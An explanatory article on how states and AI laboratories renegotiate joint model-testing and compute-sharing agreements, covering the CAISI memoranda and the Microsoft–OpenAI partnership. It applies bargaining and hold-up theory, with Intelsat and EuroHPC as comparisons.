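# Renegotiation of joint AI evaluation and compute-sharing agreements between states and between laboratories

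## The agreements, and what it means to renegotiate one

States and AI laboratories make agreements to test AI models together and to share the computing capacity that runs them, and they can renegotiate those agreements. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests advanced models before companies release them, said that it had renegotiated its earlier testing agreements, which dated from 2024 and were with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new terms were meant to reflect directives from the secretary of commerce and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said that both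 partnerships continue under "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

A court probably could not have stopped either side from reopening the terms. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) called the original memoranda "non-legally binding agreements". The testing is also voluntary, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* makes clear, so the companies could have rejected the new terms and stopped sending models. Presumably both sides thought a revised agreement was better than none. Whether that is enough to make such agreements last, and who gains when a party reopens one, depend on what the parties exchange and what they could do without each other.

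### The parties and what they exchange

A joint evaluation agreement sets the terms of access and disclosure under which one party tests another's AI models, or several parties test models together. A compute-sharing agreement lets one party use AI computing capacity ("compute") that another party wholly or partly owns, hosts or finances.

Two laboratories can test each other's models. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their in-house tests for misaligned behaviour on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the results. A laboratory can also let one or more states test its models. Microsoft signed with CAISI in May 2026 and announced a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review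 AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. States can also work together on what a laboratory has shown to one of them. In 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, planned to collaborate with its British counterpart in giving Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Laboratories can also make agreements with private evaluators. OpenAI has signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

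Microsoft and OpenAI are the obvious example of compute sharing. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's products on its Azure cloud, and the two companies have tied that hosting to a licence and a share of revenue. The definition also covers a government that lends time on a national supercomputer to a laboratory or an allied government.

The two kinds of agreement cover different goods. Compute is rival, meaning that one party cannot use a chip while another is using it. It has a market price because other suppliers also rent out chips. The owner can also withdraw it, in which case the owner has given up only the hours already used.

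Knowledge gained from testing a model is as useful to a second reader as to the first, and it has almost no market price. Most importantly, it cannot be returned. ITPro reports that OpenAI gives outside evaluators access to model checkpoints (saved copies of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each evaluation requires. OpenAI can end that access at any time, but the evaluators will still remember what they saw. This gives laboratories a reason to bargain hard in advance over how the other side may use what it learns, and they do. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they worry about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

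*OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a draft pact between the same two companies that approaches the problem differently. Each would test the other's commercial models through an API (a programming interface that returns a model's answers without exposing the model itself), and neither would keep data from the tests. This makes what they exchange a little more like compute, because the owner can cut off an API. But a ban on keeping data covers files, and engineers would still remember any weaknesses they found in the other company's models.

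Real agreements mix the two goods. Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI covers data centres, which Microsoft could in principle switch off, and a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. If the partnership broke up, the parties could divide the machines more easily than they could divide what Microsoft's engineers had learned from the models.

### Renegotiation, breach, exit, expiry, renewal

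Renegotiation is a change to the terms of an agreement in force that all its parties accept. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive and that OpenAI could now serve its products through any cloud provider. By the autumn, OpenAI's newest models were entering private preview on Google's cloud, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Google just made an unexpected AI deal*. A change still counts as renegotiation when a party accepts worse terms because the alternative is worse still.

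A party breaches an agreement when it fails, openly or in secret, to do what the agreement requires. If the cross-testing pact came into force and one laboratory secretly kept the other's data, that would be a breach, and the other laboratory might well never discover it.

Exit means leaving an agreement, under a withdrawal clause or without one. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of independent evaluators, but they can limit the evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations, as the Associated Press pointed out in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in La Nación. A laboratory would need nobody's consent to do so. Exit differs from renegotiation mainly in this respect, since renegotiation always requires the other party's consent, although the threat of exit often persuades that party to agree.

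An agreement expires when its term ends. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, for instance, continue through 2030. Renewal is a new agreement to continue after expiry. The Anthropic–OpenAI exercise of 2025 was a pilot that ended when both companies published their findings, and the draft pact of September 2026 would renew the cooperation on firmer terms. It is unclear how far the talks got. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies were close to signing, while Rai stressed that details could still change.

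Renegotiation and renewal both involve bargaining over terms, but they differ in what happens if the talks fail. If a renegotiation fails, the old terms stay in force, so a party that likes them can refuse to change them. If a renewal fails, the agreement ends, which puts the party that needs it more in a weaker position. A laboratory on a series of five one-year leases may pay the same rent in the first year as one on a five-year lease, but it has to negotiate its terms again every year.

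Some events fit none of these headings. During 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's institute before release, then withdrew the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither the laboratories nor the British had agreed to any change, but a state outside the agreement had made it harder to carry out and later made it easier again.

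CAISI is a harder case. The office, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Whether that is a breach depends on whether the office had promised the laboratories that it would publish. When NIST announced the 2024 memoranda, it listed access to models, joint research and feedback to the companies, but did not mention publication. If the memoranda also left it out, the office neither broke nor changed a term, because none covered publication.

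### Why there are always gaps

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party must do in every possible situation, in terms an outsider could check. Real contracts are incomplete, and economists have developed a large theory about them, mostly with factories and their suppliers in mind. Applying that theory to AI agreements is an inference, but an easy one, because the subjects of these agreements change so fast.

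The 2024 memoranda gave the US institute access to "major new models" before and after public release. This wording leaves open which models are major, how long before release access must begin, and whether the terms cover a powerful model that a company uses internally but never releases. A drafter in August 2024 could have settled some of these questions, but only by guessing what companies would be building two years later.

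Tests are no easier to specify in advance. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only an AI system's final answer, such as whether it had booked the right flight. With agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, a tester who does not see every step can miss a serious mistake, he said in the full story, which La Nación carried. Parties who signed an agreement before that change would have had little reason to include access to an agent's step-by-step records. In compute-sharing agreements, the parties cannot know future chip prices. A tenant whose rent is fair today will overpay if new chips halve the market price and underpay if a shortage doubles it.

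The parties can try to name the uncertain event and attach a consequence to it, as Microsoft and OpenAI did. Under the terms that OpenAI published in October 2025, the revenue share was to last until a panel of experts verified that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most work as well as people can, had arrived. The companies needed a panel because they could foresee the event but had no measurement that would settle whether it had happened. Six months later they dropped the condition. Payments now run through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, up to a total cap. OpenAI said the amendment was meant to provide simplicity and predictability, and a calendar date serves those aims better than a verdict on AGI.

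CAISI's new agreements, by contrast, have what NIST called "the flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". Loose wording lets the parties avoid a formal amendment each time a new kind of model appears. It also lets each party interpret the terms its own way, so some of the bargaining happens in the daily running of the agreement instead of during amendment.

### What stands behind the terms

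If the host under a commercial lease of computing capacity cuts off a paying tenant, the tenant can sue and collect damages. The lease can still be renegotiated, because courts protect the parties only against breach. A court enforces whatever terms the parties have at the time, including any amendment both have signed. The parties can usually agree to remove even a clause that forbids changes.

A memorandum of understanding cannot be enforced in court. A party that ignores one usually loses only the other side's cooperation and some of its own reputation. The draft OpenAI–Anthropic pact would have been stronger, since the companies were reportedly negotiating a legally binding text.

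How strongly an agreement can be enforced is separate from how hard it is to renegotiate. Treaties are often weakly enforced. They are binding in international law, but a state can normally bring another before an international court only if the other has consented to that court's jurisdiction, and the injured state's main remedy is to suspend its own obligations. A treaty can still be harder to renegotiate than a lease, because amending it is often a slow, public process that goes through national legislatures, whereas two companies can amend a lease quickly. A lease is strongly enforceable but easy to renegotiate, while a memorandum is weakly enforceable and also easy to renegotiate.

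Parties without a court can use verification, escrow and bonds instead. Verification means gathering evidence to judge whether another party is complying. In escrow, a third party holds money, keys, hardware or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and releases them only on stated conditions. A bond is something of value that a party forfeits if it is found in breach. All three work better with a long response window, which is the time a party has to act on a rival's breach before the breach becomes decisive.

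### A shared cluster, and two views of renegotiation

A small example makes the argument easier to follow. A and B, which may be laboratories or states, share a computing cluster that is worth 100 units a year to them together. If they part, A can get 30 a year on its own and B can get 20. These figures are their outside options: what each can get if it leaves the agreement. The surplus is the value the agreement creates beyond the sum of the outside options:

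100 − (30 + 20) = 50.

Any division that gives A between 30 and 80, and B the remainder, leaves both at least as well off as parting would.

On one view, the power to renegotiate destroys commitment, because neither party has much reason to rely on a promise that can be rewritten later. A party that has made a sunk investment, one it cannot recover if the agreement ends, is open to hold-up, in which its partner uses that investment to get better terms. Threats also lose force, since after a breach both sides may prefer to forget it and go back to sharing the 50. They would carry out the threat only if their plan of rewards and punishments were renegotiation-proof, meaning that at no point would they all prefer to switch to another part of the same plan.

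On the opposite view, renegotiation lets agreements survive surprises. Suppose B runs the cluster, pays A a fixed 60 a year and keeps the other 40. Then a power shortage idles a quarter of the machines, and the year's value drops from 100 to 75. After paying A, B has 15 left, which is less than the 20 it could make alone, so it leaves, and A is left with 30. If A had accepted 45 instead, B would have kept 30, and both would have done better than they did apart.

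Each view is partly right, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose only B can see how many machines are running. B can then claim a shortage in a normal year, get the payment reduced to 45, and keep 55 instead of 40. Suppose also that real shortages come one year in five, and that after a split the two can start afresh the next year. If A grants every request, B will ask every year, and A will always get 45. If A refuses every request, it gets 60 in four years out of five and 30 in the fifth, an average of 54. So A does better by refusing, even though this destroys 25 units of surplus in every bad year. With a power meter that both sides trusted, A could grant requests only in real shortages and would average 57.

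## How the gains are divided, and why the division is reopened

Together, A and B make 50 units a year more from the shared cluster than they could apart, and they have to agree how to divide that gain. Economists have two main models for predicting the division. The models differ on how much a better outside option is worth, and therefore on when a party can profitably reopen a settled division.

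### Splitting the difference

John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), started from four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. It should waste nothing. It should treat two parties alike if their positions are alike. It should not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains, and it should stay the same if divisions that nobody would have chosen become unavailable. Nash proved that only one rule meets all four: choose the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If A receives a, that product is

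(a − 30) × (100 − a − 20) = (a − 30) × (80 − a).

The product is largest when the two brackets are equal, at a = 55. So A gets 55 and B gets 45, and each party receives its outside option plus half the surplus of 50.

Now suppose A opens its own data centre and could make 50 a year alone. The cluster is still worth 100 and B could still make only 20 alone, so the surplus falls to 30. A gets 50 + 15 = 65 and B gets 20 + 15 = 35. A gains 10 a year at B's expense merely by being able to leave, so it would pay up to 10 a year for a data centre it never intended to use, even though that spending would leave the two of them with less in total.

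The surplus is split equally because of the condition that treats the parties alike. A tougher bargainer might get more than half. In the earlier version of the example, B paid A a fixed 60, which gave A three-fifths of the surplus.

### Offers and counter-offers

Ariel Rubinstein modelled the process of bargaining in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). One party proposes a division, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer after a delay. Delay makes any division worth less to both parties, because each values a unit received in the next round at only δ units now, where δ is a number below 1.

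Suppose the party making an offer can secure x of the 100 in gains. The responder could reject the offer and secure x by making its own in the next round. That is worth δx today, so the responder will accept δx now but nothing less. The proposer keeps the rest, so x = 100 − δx, or x = 100/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6. As the delay between offers shrinks, δ approaches 1 and the division approaches 50 and 50. If one party is more patient, it gets a larger share. For example, if offers come quickly and A discounts the future at 5% a year while B discounts it at 15%, A gets 75.

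The outside options do not affect this calculation. Suppose neither party earns anything during a deadlock, but either can leave for good, in which case A would make 30 alone and B would make 20. A might threaten to leave unless it gets 55, but B need not believe the threat, because A would be giving up 50 to get 30. Under what economists call the outside-option principle, an outside option affects the division only if it is worth more than the party would get by staying. A's new data centre, worth 50, therefore does not change the division. If it were worth 60, B would have to offer A 60, but no more.

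Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky connected the two models in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986). The split depends on what happens while the parties fail to agree. If A and B can run their own machines during a deadlock and earn 30 and 20, alternating offers lead to Nash's split of 55 and 45. The split is the same if an outside event might end the talks at any moment and leave both parties with only their outside options.

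Renegotiation is different because the old terms stay in force during the talks. If those terms are 55 and 45 and a court would enforce them, B can refuse to discuss A's new data centre, since A would lose 5 a year by leaving. In the contracts of this kind that W. Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson analysed in *Investments, Holdup, and the Form of Market Contracts* (1993), the parties change the price only when one of them would otherwise leave, and then only by enough to make that party stay.

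| A's outside option | Each earns its outside option during a deadlock | Nobody earns anything during a deadlock | Old terms of 55 and 45 stay in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A 55, B 45 | A 50, B 50 | A 55, B 45 |
| 50 | A 65, B 35 | A 50, B 50 | A 55, B 45 |
| 60 | A 70, B 30 | A 60, B 40 | A 60, B 40 |

Applying these models to AI agreements is an inference, but it is often fairly clear which column applies. The last column fits an enforceable lease in the middle of its term. Once the lease expires, the first column fits two laboratories that each have other machines to use during the talks. The middle column fits two states that have put all their chips in one building and shut it down until they agree. Under a memorandum of understanding, the old terms protect neither side during the talks, so the bargaining looks more like a renewal.

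Evidence from wage bargaining suggests that outside options often matter less than Nash's formula implies. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (2020), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and colleagues studied four Austrian reforms of unemployment benefits. Higher benefits improve a worker's outside option, and standard Nash models predict that wages rise by 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefits, but they rose by less than one cent. However, workers seldom quit to live on benefits, whereas an AI laboratory with its own data centre may well be willing to leave an agreement.

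### Why a long future makes the terms harder to settle

In both models the parties agree immediately, but real negotiations can last for years. James Fearon offered an explanation in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Political scientists had mostly argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheater then has more to lose. Fearon accepted this but added that states must first choose among several workable agreements, and the longer an agreement will last, the more it is worth holding out for good terms. He modelled the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which both sides lose while they wait and whoever gives way first gets the worse deal.

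Suppose the cluster agreement has expired. Because of its new data centre, A wants 65 a year for itself and 35 for B, while B wants to keep the old split of 55 and 45. Until they agree, A earns 50 a year and B earns 20. If the cluster has only two useful years left, B should give way now, since it would then get 2 × 35 = 70, compared with 20 + 45 = 65 if it held out for a year and then won.

If the cluster has ten years left, B gets 350 by conceding now. Holding out for a year gets it 20 + 9 × 45 = 425 if A then concedes, and 20 + 9 × 35 = 335 if B itself then concedes. So B should hold out if it thinks the chance that A will concede is greater than one in six. A loses only 5 by waiting a year, so it should hold out if it thinks the chance that B will concede is greater than one in eighteen. Both may well wait, and together they lose 30 units of surplus for each year they do.

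The same ten years discourage cheating. Suppose B has the 45, and can secretly take another 30 units of machine time in one year before A finds out and ends the agreement. With two years left, cheating brings 75 + 20 = 95 and honesty brings 90. With ten years left, cheating at once brings 255 and honesty brings 450. (B would still gain by cheating in the last year, so formal models usually leave the end date uncertain.)

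One objection is that in Rubinstein's model, two fully informed parties who can divide the gains however they like will agree at once, no matter how patient they are. Fearon's delays require something more, such as a choice between only a few possible deals, or doubt about how long the other side can hold out. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul showed in *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) that a little doubt can be enough. If there is even a small chance that a party is irrevocably committed to its demand, an uncommitted party can gain by pretending to be committed, and the bargaining becomes a war of attrition.

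Parties can also make the terms less permanent. B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) that escape clauses, which let a state suspend its obligations at a cost, make trade agreements easier to reach. A planned review date can have a similar effect, because a party that accepts poor terms will get another chance to negotiate, but it also makes the other party's good terms less secure.

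Fearon's argument also implies that parties have little reason to fight over terms they do not expect anyone to enforce. This may partly explain why AI companies were willing to sign non-binding memoranda on testing with the US government. If so, quick signatures are weak evidence that the parties would agree as easily on a binding text.

### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI have divided the gains from their partnership at least six times. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a merger decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, states that Microsoft also became solely responsible for commercialising the technology the partnership produced. OpenAI was then a small research laboratory and presumably had poor outside options.

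Microsoft invested again in March 2021, and OpenAI gained some right to commercialise its technology. OpenAI had begun selling access to its GPT-3 model the year before, so it no longer depended entirely on Microsoft to find customers. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft invested a further $10 billion. The CMA found that the new terms required Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy their capacity. Microsoft gave up its unused right to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. ChatGPT's success probably made OpenAI more attractive to other investors and hosts, but Azure remained its exclusive cloud provider.

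OpenAI's need for computing power then outgrew what Microsoft could supply, which strained the relationship, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. In January 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it had exchanged its exclusivity on new capacity for a right of first refusal, or the first chance to supply it. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy Azure services and kept its API exclusive to Azure. OpenAI had new alternatives to Microsoft because SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX were willing to build data centres with it. Their joint venture, Stargate, had a planned initial investment of $100 billion, and the CMA noted that Microsoft's waivers had enabled OpenAI to pursue it.

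Ámbito reports that the next agreement took nearly a year of difficult talks. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced in October, it gave up its right of first refusal and backed OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In return, it held a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's licence ran to 2032 and covered models built after AGI. By then OpenAI could turn to Stargate for capacity. The agreement also improved Microsoft's outside option by letting it pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

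In April 2026 Microsoft gave up its remaining exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* presents this as an exchange in which Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. Microsoft also accepted the cap on OpenAI's payments to it, and OpenAI gave up the possibility that AGI would end those payments early. Amazon had given OpenAI a strong alternative two months earlier. According to Index.vn, a secondary source, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion, and the two companies added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion cloud contract.

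At the end of October 2026, the latest terms gave Microsoft a 24% stake in OpenAI and a 20% revenue share, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), though neither company has confirmed the 20% figure. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September, more than it made from Xbox. The $10 billion combines payments for computing with the revenue share, so it does not show how the two companies divide the surplus.

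The sequence fits the general idea that better outside options lead to better terms. It fits less well with the last column of the table, in which B holds A to the old terms until A would rather leave. Microsoft had contracts running to 2030 and made concessions anyway, most likely because exclusivity had become wasteful. If Microsoft could not supply all the computing that OpenAI could profitably use, the old terms reduced the total gains, and relaxing them created new gains for the companies to divide. This would explain why OpenAI kept offering Azure commitments, equity and guaranteed payments in exchange for looser terms.

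Exclusivity also differs from most terms because it directly restricts the other side's outside options. After Microsoft allowed OpenAI to build with others in January 2025, OpenAI came to the October talks with alternatives that the earlier contract would have ruled out. A party that trades away exclusivity should therefore expect to make further concessions in the next round, and should ask for more in return than the immediate concession seems to be worth.

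### Intelsat writes the next negotiation into the treaty

Intelsat, which ran the first global communications satellite system, handled the problem differently. Governments founded it in August 1964 on explicitly temporary terms, which a permanent settlement would later replace. Each member's quota set both its share of the costs and its votes. The annex to the Special Agreement that accompanied the founding treaty gave 61% to Comsat, the private company that represented the United States, 8.4% to Britain, 6.1% each to France and West Germany, and 3.75% to Canada. Later members could receive no more than 17% in total, taken proportionally from existing quotas, so Comsat's quota could never fall below 50.6% (61% × 0.83).

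However, Comsat could not govern alone. Under the Agreement Establishing Interim Arrangements (1964), major decisions required votes that exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5. Comsat therefore needed allies such as Britain and France, who had 14.5 votes between them. The other members had only 39 votes in total, so they could not pass a major decision without Comsat. If certain decisions were still deadlocked after sixty days, the margin fell to 8.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 votes, so Comsat could then pass those decisions with their support and no European votes.

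These terms reflected each side's outside options in 1964. The United States could build and launch satellites by itself, and the Europeans could not. But a global telephone network is of little use without other countries to connect, so the United States had good reason to offer terms that others would accept. The interim treaty also required the governing committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, which gave the other members a reason to accept a poor share for the time being.

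Intelsat's conference on permanent terms ran from February 1969 to May 1971. That length is consistent with Fearon's argument, although membership had also grown a great deal, which would have slowed any negotiation. The agreements of August 1971, which came into force in February 1973, replaced fixed quotas with shares based on each member's use of the satellites. Intelsat recalculated the shares every year, and members whose shares rose compensated those whose shares fell.

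No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the new board of governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the governors, however many votes those three had. Comsat could still block a decision under the weighted rule, since the other governors might have only 60% of the votes, but it could not block one that nearly all of them supported.

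The United States could have kept its majority in Intelsat for longer, because the interim terms stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them. It probably conceded because it wanted a single worldwide system and the other members could weaken that system by building regional ones. The 1971 agreement allowed members to set up separate international systems, but they first had to consult Intelsat about technical compatibility and economic harm, which made the process slower.

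Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that Intelsat is a better model for an international AGI project than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because most uses of AGI would be commercial.

### Contribution, use and need

Intelsat's change from quotas to usage shows how a formula can replace some renegotiation. If shares follow use, a member whose traffic doubles gets a larger share without having to ask for it. Such a rule works better for satellites than for computing. An Intelsat member that used more also had to invest more, so it had no reason to inflate its use. If members of a shared AI cluster earned next year's machine time by using machine time this year, and paid nothing extra, each would run pointless jobs to protect its share.

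EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputer programme, bases shares of computing time on contributions. Under its 2021 regulation, the Union receives time on each top-end machine in proportion to what it paid, up to half the total, and the participating countries receive the rest. For LUMI, a machine in Finland, the countries divide their half according to what each contributed.

Contributions are easy to measure when everyone pays in euros, but when one country brings cheap electricity, another chips and another researchers, the parties have to agree on prices for all three. Dividing the gains by contribution also leaves poorer countries with little. EuroHPC in effect divides access between governments by what they pay, but it reduces this problem by awarding the Union's own share on merit and need. It does this through competitive calls, which are judged by experts and open to applicants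 from any participating country. Commercial users can receive at most a fifth of the Union's share.

The weakness of dividing by need is that every applicant will say its project is urgent and large. Expert review works tolerably well for scientific projects whose proposals reviewers can read, but it would work badly for states that wanted to keep the purpose of their training runs secret.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed recent proposal for a multinational project. Under it, middle-sized economies would pool computing capacity, researchers and data so that they could build frontier models without depending on the United States or China. The paper estimates that the United States holds 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%. Members would share the costs and receive guaranteed access to the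 resulting models. The argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, whereas the cost of running it grows with the number of users in each country.

That difference suggests a mixed rule, though this goes beyond what the proposal argues. Members could divide the fixed cost of training by ability to pay, as CERN does by basing contributions on national income, and each could pay for running the model according to its own use. A small country would then gain access to a frontier model without matching Germany's or France's investment.

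Abecassis and colleagues compare a partnership with importing closed models, adopting open ones, or supporting a national champion. These alternatives are also the members' outside options, and their value differs from member to member. A country with a strong AI company could demand better terms than one that would otherwise have to import everything. As open models improve, every member's outside option improves and the surplus from the partnership shrinks, even if the project itself goes well. A fixed formula for shares would not adjust to either change, so members would probably renegotiate.

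### Paying a rival to stay out of the race

In all these cases the parties divide the gains from building something together. A leader in AI might instead share its gains with a laggard so that the laggard does not build at all. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when such a bargain could hold without a court to enforce it.

In one model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI, and one starts ahead. In each period, a state can fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. The first state to pass an unknown threshold reaches transformative AI and receives a benefit in every later period, while the other suffers a loss. The states can strike a bargain in which the laggard does no research and the leader, whenever it makes a discovery, gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between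 them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both return to racing.

Whether both sides accept this bargain depends on how many discoveries separate the leader from the laggard. In one numerical example, a state doing research makes a discovery 40% of the time, each discovery has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI, and the loss per period from losing the race is four times the gain from winning it. If the laggard is two discoveries behind, both sides prefer the bargain. If it is one behind, it would rather race because it might win. If it is three or more behind, it poses too little threat, and the leader stops sharing. If the loss from losing only equals the gain from winning, the bargain is impossible at any gap because the leader has too little to fear.

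Cash payments can fail where sharing technology works. If the leader pays the laggard in cash, the gap between them grows with every discovery until the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing just before that point. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids this because it keeps the laggard able to race. Stafford and Trager find that its advantage over cash is greatest when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. Under other conditions, cash works and sharing technology does not.

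Sharing technology as a side payment has serious limits. The leader keeps the final discovery, so the laggard has to accept second place permanently. A state that expects second place to mean domination may refuse any amount of older technology. The leader also cannot take back what it has taught, and if that knowledge helps the laggard more than expected, the gap narrows enough to make racing look attractive again.

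API access is safer for the leader, which can end it at any time, but the laggard learns much less from it about building AI systems. In terms of the model, API access is probably more like cash than technology, because the laggard enjoys the benefits while its ability to race declines, and it has to worry that the leader will switch the service off.

The main historical test is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and gained a right to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban without that right. They added it after objections from states without weapons, some of which were close to being able to build a bomb. This supports the idea that a credible threat to race wins better terms. Stafford and Trager acknowledge, however, that the historian Dane Swango disputes whether the United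 States ever meant the treaty as a trade, and that several studies have found civilian nuclear assistance makes recipients more likely to pursue weapons. One of those studies also found that states in the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme, so the assistance may have been dangerous by itself and useful only when recipients had also promised not to acquire weapons.

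## Sunk investment in shared compute

A party that builds its own data centre improves its outside option, but a party that adapts to its partner's data centre gets nothing it could use elsewhere. If the adapting party expects its partner to exploit this, it may decide not to spend at all.

### The hold-up problem

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described the danger in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In their example, a printer installs a press and prints for a publisher at $5,500 a day, which just covers the cost of buying and running the press. The best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its payment to just over $3,500, and the printer will still accept. A printer that foresees losing almost $2,000 a day will not install the press.

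The paper's best-known historical case is much weaker than its logic. Klein and his co-authors argued that Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies, held up General Motors in the 1920s until General Motors bought it. Ronald Coase examined the records for *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000) and concluded that no hold-up had occurred.

The same problem can arise in the shared cluster. Suppose B can spend 30 on adapting its software and site to the cluster. This raises the joint value from 100 to 150, a net gain of 20, but the work is worth nothing anywhere else. If the parties renegotiate afterwards and split the extra 50 equally, B gets 25 and is 5 worse off than if it had not invested. B therefore does not invest, and A misses out on the 25 it would have received without spending anything.

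Once B has spent the 30, it cannot ask A to take that into account, because the money is gone whether or not they agree. B therefore needs a promise before it invests. A share of more than 60% of the extra value would be enough, since 60% of 50 is 30. So would an equal split plus a payment from A of more than 5, conditional on the investment. With a payment of 10, B would gain 5 overall and A would gain 15.

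It is difficult to prove that B has met the condition. A court can check that B installed a transformer, but it can hardly judge how well B's engineers tuned their training code. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Oliver Hart and John Moore studied a buyer and a seller who can see each other's investments, although a court cannot. The court can see whether they traded, but if they did not, it cannot tell which of them refused. Because the buyer and seller can also rewrite the price at any time, they generally invest too little, however carefully they draft the contract.

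### What a party can take with it

Chips are the easiest part of a data centre to reuse. Their owner can sell them or rent them to someone else, and most code written for one Nvidia machine will run on another. Buildings, cooling systems and grid connections stay where they are, but they still have value if other tenants want the site, so in a busy market only part of a host's spending is sunk. The tenant usually pays to fit its code to a particular cluster's chips and network, and much of that work is useless elsewhere.

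Even chips are not perfectly interchangeable. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays between sites and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1, its Memphis data centre, to its other data centres. An owner that cannot use its own machines well has a worse outside option than their purchase price suggests, though another company might still pay well for them.

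### When sunk spending holds the parties together

If both parties make investments that are useless elsewhere, both have more to lose by leaving. Suppose B moves so much of its work to the cluster that it would make nothing on its own, instead of 20. Suppose A also tailors its machines to B's work, so that without B they would bring in 10 instead of 30. The joint value stays at 100 to isolate the effect on bargaining. Nash's rule for dividing the surplus then gives the following results.

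| Who has specialised | A's outside option | B's outside option | Surplus | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 20 | 50 | A 55, B 45 |
| Only B | 30 | 0 | 70 | A 65, B 35 |
| Both | 10 | 0 | 90 | A 55, B 45 |

When only B specialises, it loses 10 to A. When both specialise to the same extent, the division returns to 55 and 45, but each party now loses 45 rather than 25 by leaving. A's specialisation also protects the terms from outside offers. Suppose the old terms stay in force during talks. Before A specialises, a rival's offer of 70 for A's machines would force B to match it. Once A has tailored the machines to B, they are worth 20 less to the rival, which would offer only 50. A already gets 55, so it cannot credibly threaten to leave.

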